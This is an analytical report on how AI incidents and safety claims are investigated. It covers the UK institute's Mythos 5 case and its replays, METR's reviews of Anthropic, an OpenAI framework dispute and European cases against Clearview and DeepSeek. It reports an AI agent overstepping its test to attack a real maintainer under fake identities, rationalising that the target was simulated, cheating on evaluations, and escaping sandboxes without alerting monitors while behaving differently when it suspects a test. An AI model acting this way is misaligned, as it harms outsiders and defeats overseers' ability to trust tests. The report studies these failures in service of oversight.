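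The researchers ran two tests from each version of the summary. In the first, the model resumed its task for up to 50 turns while a simulator with no internet connection invented realistic replies to its commands. In the second, they asked the model whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the exercise. They ran the first test 225 times on each of ten models, with 25 runs at each of nine levels of clarification.

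Mythos 5 needed about four clarifications before it said, more often than not, that the attack was harmful and out of scope. Even with all 16 clarifications, it still continued the attack in every run, counting preparations as well as attempts.

The researchers then added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack. Mythos 5 still attacked in three of 25 runs. Järviniemi and colleagues find this concerning, and it is, though they acknowledge that developers would normally put such an instruction in the prompt. The model did not attack in the other 22 runs, which suggests that a plain prohibition would probably have prevented most of the July attacks. The institute had not given its agents that instruction in July, and its absence may be more to blame than the October report suggests. The comparison is imperfect because the prohibition was added to the 16 clarifications, and an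 agent in July would have had neither.

When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for saying no. The most common was that the maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for Anthropic's coding assistant, which Mythos 5 cited as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, though many human programmers keep such a file. Mythos 5 also argued that the exercise had to be solvable, which assumes that attacking the maintainer was the intended solution. The researchers catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument, all for the conclusion that the target was simulated.

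They call this "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model's reasoning favoured whatever conclusion would let it finish the task. The one-sidedness of the arguments is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the maintainer was in fact real and a bad argument for a true conclusion is easier to miss. Stronger evidence is that Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, which makes the errors hard to attribute to a lack of ability.

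To see whether the July incident was a fluke, the researchers also tested eight models in 100 similar invented scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs. The figure was 32 percent for OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra, 7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.3 percent for Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5. Two models, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, never tried to.

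Anthropic ran its own replays of the July transcript. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 started the GitHub attack in 83 percent of runs from one chosen point, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models. The institute's replay began when the attack was already under way, so it measured something different. But in both replays, other models in the same position mostly behaved better, which counts against the view that the institute's set-up alone caused the attack.

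### What a replay can prove

Replay is useful to a body that cannot compel evidence because investigators need only a transcript of what the agent did and permission to keep running the model, not staff emails, internal test results or interviews. By changing one fact at a time, they can learn what the behaviour depended on, which is difficult to establish from logs alone. METR could not do this at OpenAI without access to the research model.

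Many organisations besides a government institute could hold a suitable transcript. A bank or hospital that runs an AI agent on its own systems may well have a full record of the agent's commands, but the developer still controls the model and often its complete written reasoning. Obsolete noticed that at one point in the August material, an AI system assigned to summarise Mythos 5's reasoning had apparently refused, and its objection appeared in place of the summary. For the October report, the institute had access to the full reasoning of every model it analysed, with the cyber filters off. An ordinary customer could not have repeated the work under those conditions.

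The results also depend on details that a developer could reasonably dispute. Six of seven models frequently attacked in circumstances where they had answered yes when asked whether an attack would harm a real person. When the researchers asked instead whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between answer and behaviour. The simulator was a version of Petri, Anthropic's published auditing tool, and it ran on Anthropic's Opus 5. Opus 5 also classified the results, including its own. METR had the same problem with GPT-5.6 Sol.

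Models increasingly recognise when they are in a simulation. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89 percent of the invented scenarios that the replies to its commands were fabricated, so the researchers could not trust its results and left it out of their main analysis of the July replay. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, in only 2 percent of runs, but newer Anthropic models did so much more often. Replay may therefore be less informative for the next incident than it was for this one, unless investigators can make their simulations more convincing.

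### Where the two accounts agree and differ

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared on the same day as the institute's report. Some newspapers called the two a joint review. Each organisation described its analysis as independent, but they had worked closely together and discussed their findings. Under the agreed access terms, a few researchers on each side could read the unredacted transcripts, and a larger group could read redacted versions. The agreement between their findings is good evidence that neither found a serious factual error in the other's work, but it should count for less than agreement between investigators who had never spoken.

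The institute and Anthropic agree on the basic facts, including how often Mythos 5 overstepped and the conditions in which the institute tested it. Anthropic has drawn some attention to these conditions. In its first response, the company said the incident showed a need to discuss how to evaluate capable agents safely, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported. At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contrasted the institute's deliberate choice to put the model online with the misconfiguration that had given Anthropic's models internet access in earlier incidents.

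By October, Anthropic was more critical of its model. It called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), and said the underlying failures were not necessarily specific to cyber incidents. The institute also found that the test design could not fully explain the model's conduct. The detailed admissions about faulty prompts and missing instructions come from the institute, which had no obvious reason to invent faults of its own.

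One disagreement is about what would have happened outside the test. Anthropic said that the safeguards on its general-release models would have flagged the behaviour. The institute is less reassuring about monitoring in its report, where it cites the Anthropic monitor that raised no alarm over Mythos 5's conduct in a different incident. Both statements could be true, because they concern different incidents and apparently different systems. Someone could check Anthropic's claim fairly easily by running the July transcript through the safeguards in question.

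The other disagreement, over why newer Anthropic models attacked far less often, is harder to resolve. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations differ over whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the change. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently credit better alignment, because the models that behaved better were also more likely to suspect a test. The answer matters for deciding whether to trust those models. If training improved them, they should behave better with real users too, but good behaviour that depends on suspecting a test gives no such assurance.

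More replays of the same kind would not settle that question, because the newer models might recognise those as tests too. Evidence about how Anthropic trained the models would help, but the institute did not have it and did not draw an adverse inference from its absence. The institute also suspected that training had rewarded Mythos 5 for convenient conclusions. It presented this as a hypothesis with only indirect support and recommended that researchers with access to the training process investigate further.

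Nobody had authority to decide between the two accounts. METR was the closest thing to a neutral reviewer. The institute had announced in August that it intended to have METR conduct an independent review, and in October it was sharing the transcripts and relevant access. METR could test the institute's methods and look for errors in both analyses, but it would still need Anthropic's permission to examine the training, and its conclusions would be advisory. Anthropic's own agreement with METR, announced in September, covered the company's four incidents but not this one.

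### An investigator with a stake in the answer

The institute chose the test conditions, failed to watch the test and then investigated what went wrong. It had an interest in attributing the incident to the model and in making the discovery look like a success, and the August report does both to some extent. Alongside its admissions, the institute described itself as "a capable organisation with strong safety practices" and the incident as precisely the kind of behaviour it exists to uncover.

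Kanishka Narayan, the minister responsible for AI, also told The Indian Express that "AISI caught it and stopped it quickly." That is accurate if measured from the alert on 28 July, but the first unsanctioned action was on 25 July. Since the institute is part of the government, a minister's endorsement adds little independent support.

The institute also had more warning than its account of changing model capabilities suggests. Obsolete asked why it was running agents with internet access and no better monitoring four days after OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. On 21 July, the day of that disclosure, the institute had published a post reporting cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It therefore knew that its agents looked for solutions it had not intended, although cheating on a test is very different from deceiving strangers.

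However, the institute disclosed a good deal that hurt it, including misconfigured prompts that outsiders would have had difficulty discovering. It published a 35-page technical report within about a week and paused its highest-risk cyber tests. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), posted on 1 October, said that the institute had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs evaluations, with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The institute was then ready to resume most of its testing.

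The conflict may have had a more important effect on which questions were asked. The October investigation, the most thorough part of the work, covered only how failures of alignment contributed. Mythos 5 was therefore tested in hundreds of controlled replays, while the institute itself wrote a narrative account of its management decisions. Nobody published an experiment that repeated the July runs with a correct prompt and a clear prohibition from the start. An outside investigator would probably have asked for one, because it would have been the most direct way to measure the institute's share of the blame.

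### The people the agents targeted

The maintainer did much to stop the attack. A bystander warned publicly that the code was malicious, and the maintainer closed the request. Another member of the public opened the suspicious code in a purpose-built isolated environment. The institute acknowledged that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

The affected parties had a much smaller role in the investigation. The institute worked with GitHub to notify users the model had contacted, and approached other affected parties itself. Its August account does not describe any interview with the maintainer or any opportunity for him or her to comment on the findings before publication. The stated goals of the October investigation were to understand the model's behaviour and to draw wider lessons about alignment, and neither concerned what anyone owed the maintainer.

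The institute probably did not need the maintainer's account to establish what the agent did, since it had the agent's complete record. The account would have helped it assess harm. The institute found no real-world harm, but that finding reveals little about the hours people spent reading false messages, or whether they trust contributions from strangers less as a result. Its work falls short of adjudication on harm, even though its evidence was unusually good.

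GitHub had more input. It confirmed that some of the agents' actions violated its terms of service and helped the institute remove what the agents had left on the site. The removal protected other users but also took away evidence that outsiders could have compared with the institute's account.

### The American request to withhold models

In September 2026, while the institute's own investigation was under way, the US government asked developers not to give the institute unreleased models. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. The US government reversed the request in October after British lobbying.

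The September request was not a legal order, and Anthropic had no statutory duty in Britain to supply the institute. But refusing could have harmed the company in the United States, where the government had forced two of its models off the market in June. A developer in that position has an obvious reason to comply, whatever it thinks of the institute.

The request came despite friendly relations between the two governments. According to UK AISI's record of its work, Britain and the United States signed an agreement in 2024 to test advanced models jointly and share access to them. In July 2026 the institute and its American counterpart had jointly evaluated Kimi K3, a Chinese model. These ties may have helped British officials get the decision reversed, since the institute could offer Washington something in return. Most countries have no testing body as useful to the United States and would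 have had a weaker case.

It is unclear how much the institute lost in practice. Its riskiest cyber tests were still paused for most of September, and it could continue to study the July transcripts, which no foreign government could take back. Its published comparison eventually included 300 runs on Mythos 5.1, the direct successor to Mythos 5. Without that model, the institute could not have measured how much the successor had improved, or seen that the improvement came with greater suspicion of being tested.

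A longer refusal would have damaged the institute's work on safety claims more than its work on past incidents. After an incident, an investigator with the transcript can establish much of what the agent did even if the developer stops cooperating. But outsiders cannot test a claim about an unreleased model until the developer supplies the model. Testing it after release is too late to influence the decision to release it, and testers without special permission have to work with the safeguards on.

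Dependence on access could also affect what an institute is willing to publish, as it affected METR's drafting. The British institute has to consider a foreign government as well. Its October report, released in the same month that the request was lifted, shows no obvious caution, since it describes Mythos 5 as the worst of the models tested. But readers might not know if the institute had softened a finding or decided against a test.

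Access terms could reduce some of this risk if a developer agreed in advance to keep any model involved in an incident available for replay, with its full reasoning, until the investigation ended. That would have helped METR at OpenAI. It would have helped Britain less in September, because a private agreement gives a company little protection when its own government asks it to stop. To guard against such a request, Britain would need a commitment from Washington as well as from Anthropic.

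## METR's review of Anthropic's claim that misalignment risk is low

Investigators could read transcripts from the July incidents at OpenAI and the British institute. In October 2026 METR instead reviewed a disputed forecast, Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. METR agreed with the claim but found Anthropic's case for it inadequate.

### What Anthropic claimed

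Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is 186 pages long and covers the company's models as of 15 July. One of its three main parts concerns misalignment in high-stakes settings, the danger that a model with aims its developer did not intend will use its access to important systems to help cause a catastrophe. Anthropic rated this risk "low", up from "very low" in February, but wrote that the evidence could still plausibly support the earlier rating.

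Anthropic supported the rating with eight claims. It thought its models were unlikely to be hiding strong abilities from testers, and it expected little harm from known misalignment. It thought the models were very unlikely to have severe undiscovered misalignment that was pervasive, meaning present across most situations. If such misalignment appeared only in particular contexts, Anthropic expected it to do little harm. It judged its safeguards likely to prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment, but only "somewhat likely" to prevent one from the undiscovered pervasive kind. Finally, it claimed that it had considered enough ways for things to go wrong, and that there was little risk of someone deliberately building misalignment into a model.

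Much depends on the claim about undiscovered pervasive misalignment, for which Anthropic offered four lines of evidence: its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes deliberately designed to go wrong, the current models' training, and an assessment of those models' behavior. Anthropic judged that each line made such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and that the four together made it "very unlikely".

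Combining these lines of evidence is reasonable if they can fail separately. But the first and last both depend, at least partly, on models behaving the same way in tests as in ordinary use, so both are weaker if that assumption is wrong. Anthropic listed this possibility among its limitations, saying that models may recognize when they are being tested (evaluation awareness) more often than the company believes.

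### What METR concluded

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic did not use its right to veto or redact the review. The reviewers wrote that Anthropic's comments led to small changes in wording and method but did not change their conclusions.

METR had seen more evidence a year earlier, when it reviewed less capable models. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts and other non-public evidence, some of it in interviews.

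In October 2026, METR's best guess was that the risk from the July models was low. Its main reason was that the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, which make up much of the company's own argument. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

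METR agreed because the models' capability was limited. Safeguards might continue to work on a stronger model, but a limit on capability disappears as models improve. METR's agreement therefore applies to the models of 15 July and gives little support to the same rating for their successors. In November, Anthropic again rated the misalignment risk low for Mythos 5.2, a stronger model. The blogger thezvi tentatively agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but METR's October review cannot count as evidence for that later rating.

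### Why agreement is not proof

Suppose a reviewer thinks there is an 85 percent chance that a risk is low. (METR gave no such percentage.) The reviewer will agree with the company that the risk is low if asked for a best guess, but will say no if asked whether the company has ruled out a high risk, because a 15 percent chance of being wrong about a catastrophe is large. The two answers are consistent because they apply different standards to the same evidence.

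METR's doubt about detection also matters because a "low" rating is almost no evidence if Anthropic's methods would have produced it whether the risk was low or high. A reviewer can still believe the risk is low, but needs other grounds for that belief. METR relied mostly on the models' limited capabilities.

METR had separated the two verdicts before. In May 2026, it found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its "very low" rating for the risk from automating AI research (METR, 2026). METR then published an updated review that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. A verdict of "not shown" can prompt a developer to improve its case, as METR's list of missing transcripts did at OpenAI. Anthropic would have had less reason to revise its report if METR had simply agreed with the rating.

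### The examples that readers could not see

The internal report contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A panel that had only the public report would therefore have judged the monitoring too favourably, with no way to discover its mistake. METR could tell readers whether the missing evidence helped or hurt Anthropic's case, but could not show it to them. This is much less than disclosure, but still useful. A foreign body that cannot obtain confidential records could similarly ask that a reviewer accepted by both sides read them and report only whether they strengthen or weaken the company's public case.

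METR's later work at Anthropic involved more evidence and much heavier redaction. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and includes a table of which important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepting that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. McCandlish defended them by arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give competitors a roadmap and so increase the risk.

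That reason is serious, and it will apply to many disputes about advanced models. It also means that the public may not get better evidence when a reviewer gets better access. In October METR saw one document and published its review in full. In November it saw much more but could publish only a minority of what mattered most.

### Four companies and one set of questions

METR had tried a different arrangement earlier in the year for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assesses the risk of a "rogue deployment" at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. In a rogue deployment, AI agents inside a company operate without its knowledge or permission.

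METR assessed what harmful actions the agents could take (means), why they might try (motive), and whether the companies' controls would let them (opportunity). The companies gave METR access to internal models, including the models' written reasoning, and to non-public information about their controls. The evidence on means included eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. For motive, METR (2026) charted known incidents by how far the agent had knowingly exceeded its instructions and how deceptive it had been.

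METR wrote a private report for each company. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the company could then approve which non-public evidence METR published. METR attached a redaction statement covering all four companies, like the one it later used at OpenAI. These terms let a company withhold particular facts from publication, whereas under the October terms Anthropic could have stopped the whole review.

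Asking four competitors the same questions over the same month also helps a body that depends on consent. A company that refuses stands out when its rivals have agreed, and nobody can easily dismiss the questions as aimed at one firm. But the companies could still decline to take part next time.

The writer SE Gyges considers that dependence disqualifying. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, and is too close to the company socially to meet the standards for a financial auditor. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. A month after the essay appeared, METR's October review called Anthropic's report "far from adequate" while Anthropic held a veto. This counts against the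 suspicion that METR would protect the company, but it doesn't answer the point about authority, because Anthropic could have used the veto.

### Turning "low" into a question with an answer

One reviewer may take "low" to mean less than one chance in a hundred, and another may take it to mean less than one in a million. Before a body can rule on such a claim, the parties need to agree on the threshold, the evidence, the burden of proof and the date.

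The threshold has to specify an event and a rate. thezvi similarly complained that scores on Anthropic's biological risk tests had risen without Anthropic making clear what score would have crossed the next threshold. Even when a threshold is named, people can dispute whether it has been crossed if the measurement is uncertain. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a companion to the October review, METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe from automated research, but thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold already.

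To agree on evidence, the parties to a dispute must also agree on what to count. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) describes a British test in which models tried to get out of a sandbox, a restricted environment for running software, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of the escapes that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 attempted succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. But Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16 percent of all runs. A developer could fairly cite the 16 percent figure and a critic the 45 percent figure, unless they had settled in advance which one the claim was about.

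When there is too little evidence to settle a claim, the side with the burden of proof loses. On METR's findings in October, Anthropic would have lost if it had to prove that the risk was low, and won if a critic had to prove that the risk was high. A body that can't compel evidence has good reason to put the burden on the developer, who holds most of the evidence. If the developer then withholds its records, it fails to prove its claim, and the body doesn't have to guess what the records contain.

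The date matters because models and monitoring change within months, so a claim about safeguards that was true in July might not have been true in December. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving models are weakening, some faster than the British institute had expected.

### How many clean tests a claim needs

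Suppose Anthropic had instead claimed that on 15 July Mythos 5, working as an agent under the company's normal monitoring, took a seriously harmful unauthorised action in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks. Suppose also that Anthropic had to prove this with 95 percent confidence in tests both sides had agreed on. A panel could then calculate how much testing the claim requires.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent tests all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent. Taking the natural logarithm of both sides of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives −np ≈ −3, because ln(1 − p) is about −p for small p and ln 0.05 is about −3. The upper bound is therefore about 3/n, so a bound of 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 clean tests.

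That number holds only if no test fails. If one did, the developer would need about 47,000 tests in total to support the same claim.

Published tests are usually much smaller. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs of the institute's cybersecurity tasks. If a model had cheated in none of 475 runs, the institute could have concluded only that its cheating rate was probably below about 1 in 160. The five models tested cheated in 7.8 to 14.1 percent of runs, and a few hundred runs are more than enough to detect cheating at those rates. Small samples can show that a model is unsafe much more easily than they can show that it is safe.

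The tests also have to be independent and resemble the model's real work. Running the same hundred scenarios 300 times each produces 30,000 results but gives little information about situations outside those scenarios. Even a true rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean about 100 harmful actions in a million tasks. Testers can't measure the rate of catastrophes by waiting for some to occur in a test, so a claim about catastrophe always needs an argument connecting it to the small failures they can count.

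### When the model suspects a test

The 3/n bound applies to the conditions that testers sampled. It extends to ordinary use only if the model behaves the same way there, and a model that can recognise a test may behave differently.

AISI, the British institute, regained access to unreleased American models in October and later studied a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one test, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases.

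In the worst case for the worked example, a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test. If it suspects one in 96 percent of runs, only the other 4 percent show how it behaves when it doesn't. Only 1,200 of the 30,000 clean tests would then be informative, and they would put the upper bound on the rate of serious harm at 3/1,200, or 1 in 400. A model that did serious harm once in every 400 unsuspecting tasks would appear to do so only once in 10,000 tests. To support the original claim, the developer would need about 750,000 clean tests.

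The 96 percent figure does not establish this worst case. A model might consider that it is being tested without believing it, and even if it does believe it, it might not behave differently. If the model were equally suspicious in ordinary use, its good behaviour would carry over. The error depends on how much more suspicious the model is in tests than in real work, and on how much that suspicion changes its behaviour.

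There is evidence that models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes experiments in which models did more covert harm when researchers removed their awareness of being tested, and less when researchers added it. This is a problem for safety claims because ordinary tests would then make a model look safer than it is.

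Testers cannot solve the problem by discarding every run in which the model mentions a test, because the remaining runs may include many in which it suspected one but didn't write that down. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites British tests in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time but disclosed any awareness of them in only 2.3 percent of interactions.

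Anthropic has tried to make its tests more realistic, partly by building scenarios from real internal transcripts. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that the company still considers its measures of evaluation awareness imperfect. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need white-box access, which lets them examine a model's internal workings and adjust them, for instance to suppress its awareness of a test. If Apollo is right, an outsider would need the developer's consent to get this access before settling a claim like the one in the example, because running more tests on the public version of the model would not be enough.

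### Whether OpenAI kept its own safety framework

A dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released on 5 February 2026, concerned a much narrower claim. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework, which is its published account of the safeguards it will apply as models become more dangerous. Within days of the release, the Midas Project, an American group that monitors AI companies, alleged that the framework required safeguards against misalignment for such a model and that OpenAI had released it without them.

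The allegation invoked California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. Since January 2026, the act has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. It also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about compliance. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but the act gives groups like The Midas Project no right to sue.

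OpenAI told *Fortune* that it was confident it had complied. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but said the extra safeguards applied only when a model combined high cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue goals independently over long periods. OpenAI said the model had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests, which measure related abilities, and that its internal experts agreed. The attorney general's office told *Fortune* it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

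An outside panel could decide most of this without a subpoena. The framework is public, and so is the system card, in which OpenAI described the model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI itself had classed the model as High, so nobody needed to prove that. The remaining question was mainly how to interpret a text, which courts have long experience doing. Many legal systems read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it. A panel could adopt the same rule for safety frameworks, which would have favoured The Midas Project here and would give companies a reason to write clearly.

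If the panel accepted OpenAI's reading, it would still have to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. That question is much closer to the one METR faced, because OpenAI had no definitive test for autonomy. OpenAI had also applied different burdens of proof to the two conditions. It classed the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, but treated it as lacking long-range autonomy because tests had not demonstrated it. If OpenAI had applied its cybersecurity standard to autonomy too, it might have had to add the safeguards.

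An outside body can therefore judge with more confidence whether a company kept a written commitment than whether a risk is low, provided the commitment doesn't depend on an uncertain measurement. But keeping a commitment doesn't show that a model is safe, since a company can follow a weak framework faithfully and still release a dangerous model. The company can also change the framework, as Anthropic did between its February and August reports when it changed its thresholds for automated AI research and for chemical and biological weapons. A panel would have to judge each release by the version in force at the time, and would need a dated copy from someone other than the company.

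## European regulators against Clearview AI and DeepSeek

METR and the British institute needed a developer's permission for much of what they saw, but Europe's data protection authorities have legal powers. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, they can order a company to answer questions, forbid it to use people's data and fine it. Clearview AI, an American company, and DeepSeek, a Chinese one, both replied that the law did not apply to them.

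### The fines against Clearview AI

Clearview AI collects photographs of faces from the public internet, converts each face into a numerical code and sells searches of the resulting database. A police officer can upload a picture of a stranger and get matching images with links to their source websites. Privacy groups filed complaints in five European countries in May 2021. Regulators in four of those countries fined Clearview in 2022, and the Dutch authority fined it in 2024.

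| Country | Date | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | February 2022 | €20 million |
| Britain | May 2022 | £7.5 million |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 for not complying |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million, with up to €5.1 million more if the breaches continued |

Clearview has given much the same answer everywhere, saying that it has no office or customers in the EU and does nothing that would bring it under EU law. Its chief lawyer called the Dutch decision unlawful and unenforceable. There is no public sign that Clearview has paid any of the EU fines, which total nearly €96 million. The British regulator cannot collect its separate fine while an appeal is pending.

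The French authority, the CNIL, went furthest in penalising Clearview's failure to respond. In November 2021 it gave Clearview two months to stop collecting images of people in France and to delete those it had. When Clearview did not reply, the CNIL fined it, treated its failure to cooperate as a separate breach, and threatened a further €100,000 for each day of delay. It imposed the €5.2 million penalty after Clearview sent no proof that it had complied. These penalties increased Clearview's debt but brought the CNIL no closer to collecting it, because American courts do not normally collect fines for foreign governments.

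The Dutch authority said it was examining whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally liable. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers. Executives have to travel, so a criminal case could matter to them even if the company keeps no money in Europe.

Lawsuits in the United States, where Clearview is based, had more success. In 2022 the company settled a case in Illinois by agreeing to stop selling access to its face database to most private businesses across the United States. In 2025 a federal judge approved a separate settlement that gave the people in the database a claim to 23 percent of the company's value. The main difference from Europe was that Clearview could not ignore an American court, though Illinois also had a strong privacy law.

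### The British dispute over jurisdiction

Clearview did appeal in Britain, which kept a version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. In October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against regulators, ruled that the Information Commissioner had no power to issue the fine. According to 11KBW's *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment*, a note from the barristers' chambers whose members act in the case, the tribunal found that Clearview's activities fell within the law's territorial reach but outside its subject matter, because Clearview worked for foreign police and security agencies.

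The Upper Tribunal reversed that ruling on 6 October 2025. The ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025) reports that the Commissioner won on three of four grounds. The law applies to a foreign company whose use of data is "related to" monitoring the behaviour of people in Britain, and the judges held that Clearview's use met this test. They also held that serving foreign governments does not exempt a private company from the law.

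Clearview got permission to appeal that December, and the Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) sets out three issues, relying on a summary by Privacy International, a charity supporting the Commissioner in the case. The first is whether Clearview itself monitors anyone. If it does, the appeal fails. If only its clients do, the court must decide whether Clearview's work is closely enough related to their monitoring, and whether that work is exempt because those clients are foreign states.

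The Commissioner can argue most of this from public material. Biometric Update's *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* reports that the regulator cited Clearview's own advertising, which offered "intelligence about human activities and behavioral trends". Clearview replied that collecting and organising photographs is not monitoring. It also told the court that an order to delete British residents' data would put it out of business. This is surprising because nobody could enforce the order, and it suggests that a binding order can worry a company, or its investors and customers, before any court enforces it.

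By early December the Court of Appeal had not published a judgment. If the Commissioner wins, the case returns to the First-tier Tribunal, which must decide whether Clearview broke the law and whether the fine was right. More than four years after the fine, no British tribunal has ruled on either point. Because Clearview has taken part in the British proceedings, a final answer is taking much longer than it did in France, where the company stayed silent. The British answer will carry more weight, though, since judges will have heard both sides.

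### Italy's order against DeepSeek

DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and within days its chatbot was among the most downloaded apps in the world. On 28 January Italy's data protection authority, the Garante (2025), asked the two Chinese companies behind the chatbot what information they had used to train the system and, if they had collected personal data from websites, how they had informed the people concerned. It gave them 20 days to answer.

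The companies behind DeepSeek answered in two days. According to the Garante (2025), they said that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante called this "entirely unsatisfactory". On the same day, 30 January, it ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data immediately and opened an investigation.

The Garante could reject DeepSeek's claim that it did not operate in Italy without seeing the company's records, because Italians had been downloading the app. The GDPR also requires companies to be able to show that they handle personal data lawfully, so an empty answer counted against DeepSeek. But the order could establish only that DeepSeek had not justified what it was doing, and the Garante still did not know what was in the training data.

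The order was partly effective as a restriction. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores on 29 January, and it was unclear who had removed it or why. Silicon UK's *Italy Blocks DeepSeek Over Data Concerns* reports that the Garante also asked the government to block the app. Removal from a store stops most new downloads, but it does not delete the app from phones or close the website. DeepSeek had also released R1's weights publicly, so an Italian company could run the model on its own computers, or use a copy hosted by an American cloud provider, without sending anything to DeepSeek. That would address some of the Garante's concerns about users' data, but not those about how DeepSeek had trained the model.

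Two later cases went better for the regulators. South Korea's privacy authority got DeepSeek to suspend new downloads in February 2025, and the app returned in April after the company changed its privacy terms. In June 2025 Italy's competition authority opened a case over whether DeepSeek adequately warned users that the chatbot could give false answers. DeepSeek, which had earlier denied operating in Italy, took part and negotiated the wording of its Italian warnings. The authority accepted its commitments in January 2026. Both authorities probably helped their cases by offering DeepSeek a way to keep or regain its users on terms it could meet.

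### What the regulators could reach

The authorities could decide these cases without inside evidence because the legal questions depended on facts visible from outside the companies. They could see that Clearview had collected people's faces and that DeepSeek served Italians. Individuals also helped by using their GDPR right to a copy of the data a company holds about them. Some Europeans who asked Clearview received search results showing their own photographs. A regulator can get part of a company's records from these individuals without compelling the company. The owner of a hacked server has no comparable record showing what an AI developer knew before the attack.

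The authorities could enforce their decisions only against people and things in their own territory. Customers are the easiest to reach. Sweden's authority fined the Swedish police about €250,000 in 2021 for using Clearview, and the Dutch authority warned that Dutch organisations using it could expect large fines. Such measures can close a market even if the supplier never replies, but they don't get anyone's photograph deleted from a server in the United States.

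Regulators can also act through app stores, but the stores have their own interests and legal duties. Berlin's data protection commissioner found that DeepSeek was sending users' data to China without the protections EU law requires, and asked it to fix the problem or withdraw its apps. DeepSeek did neither, so in June 2025 the commissioner reported the apps to Apple and Google as illegal content. Apple and Google then had to decide whether the commissioner was right.

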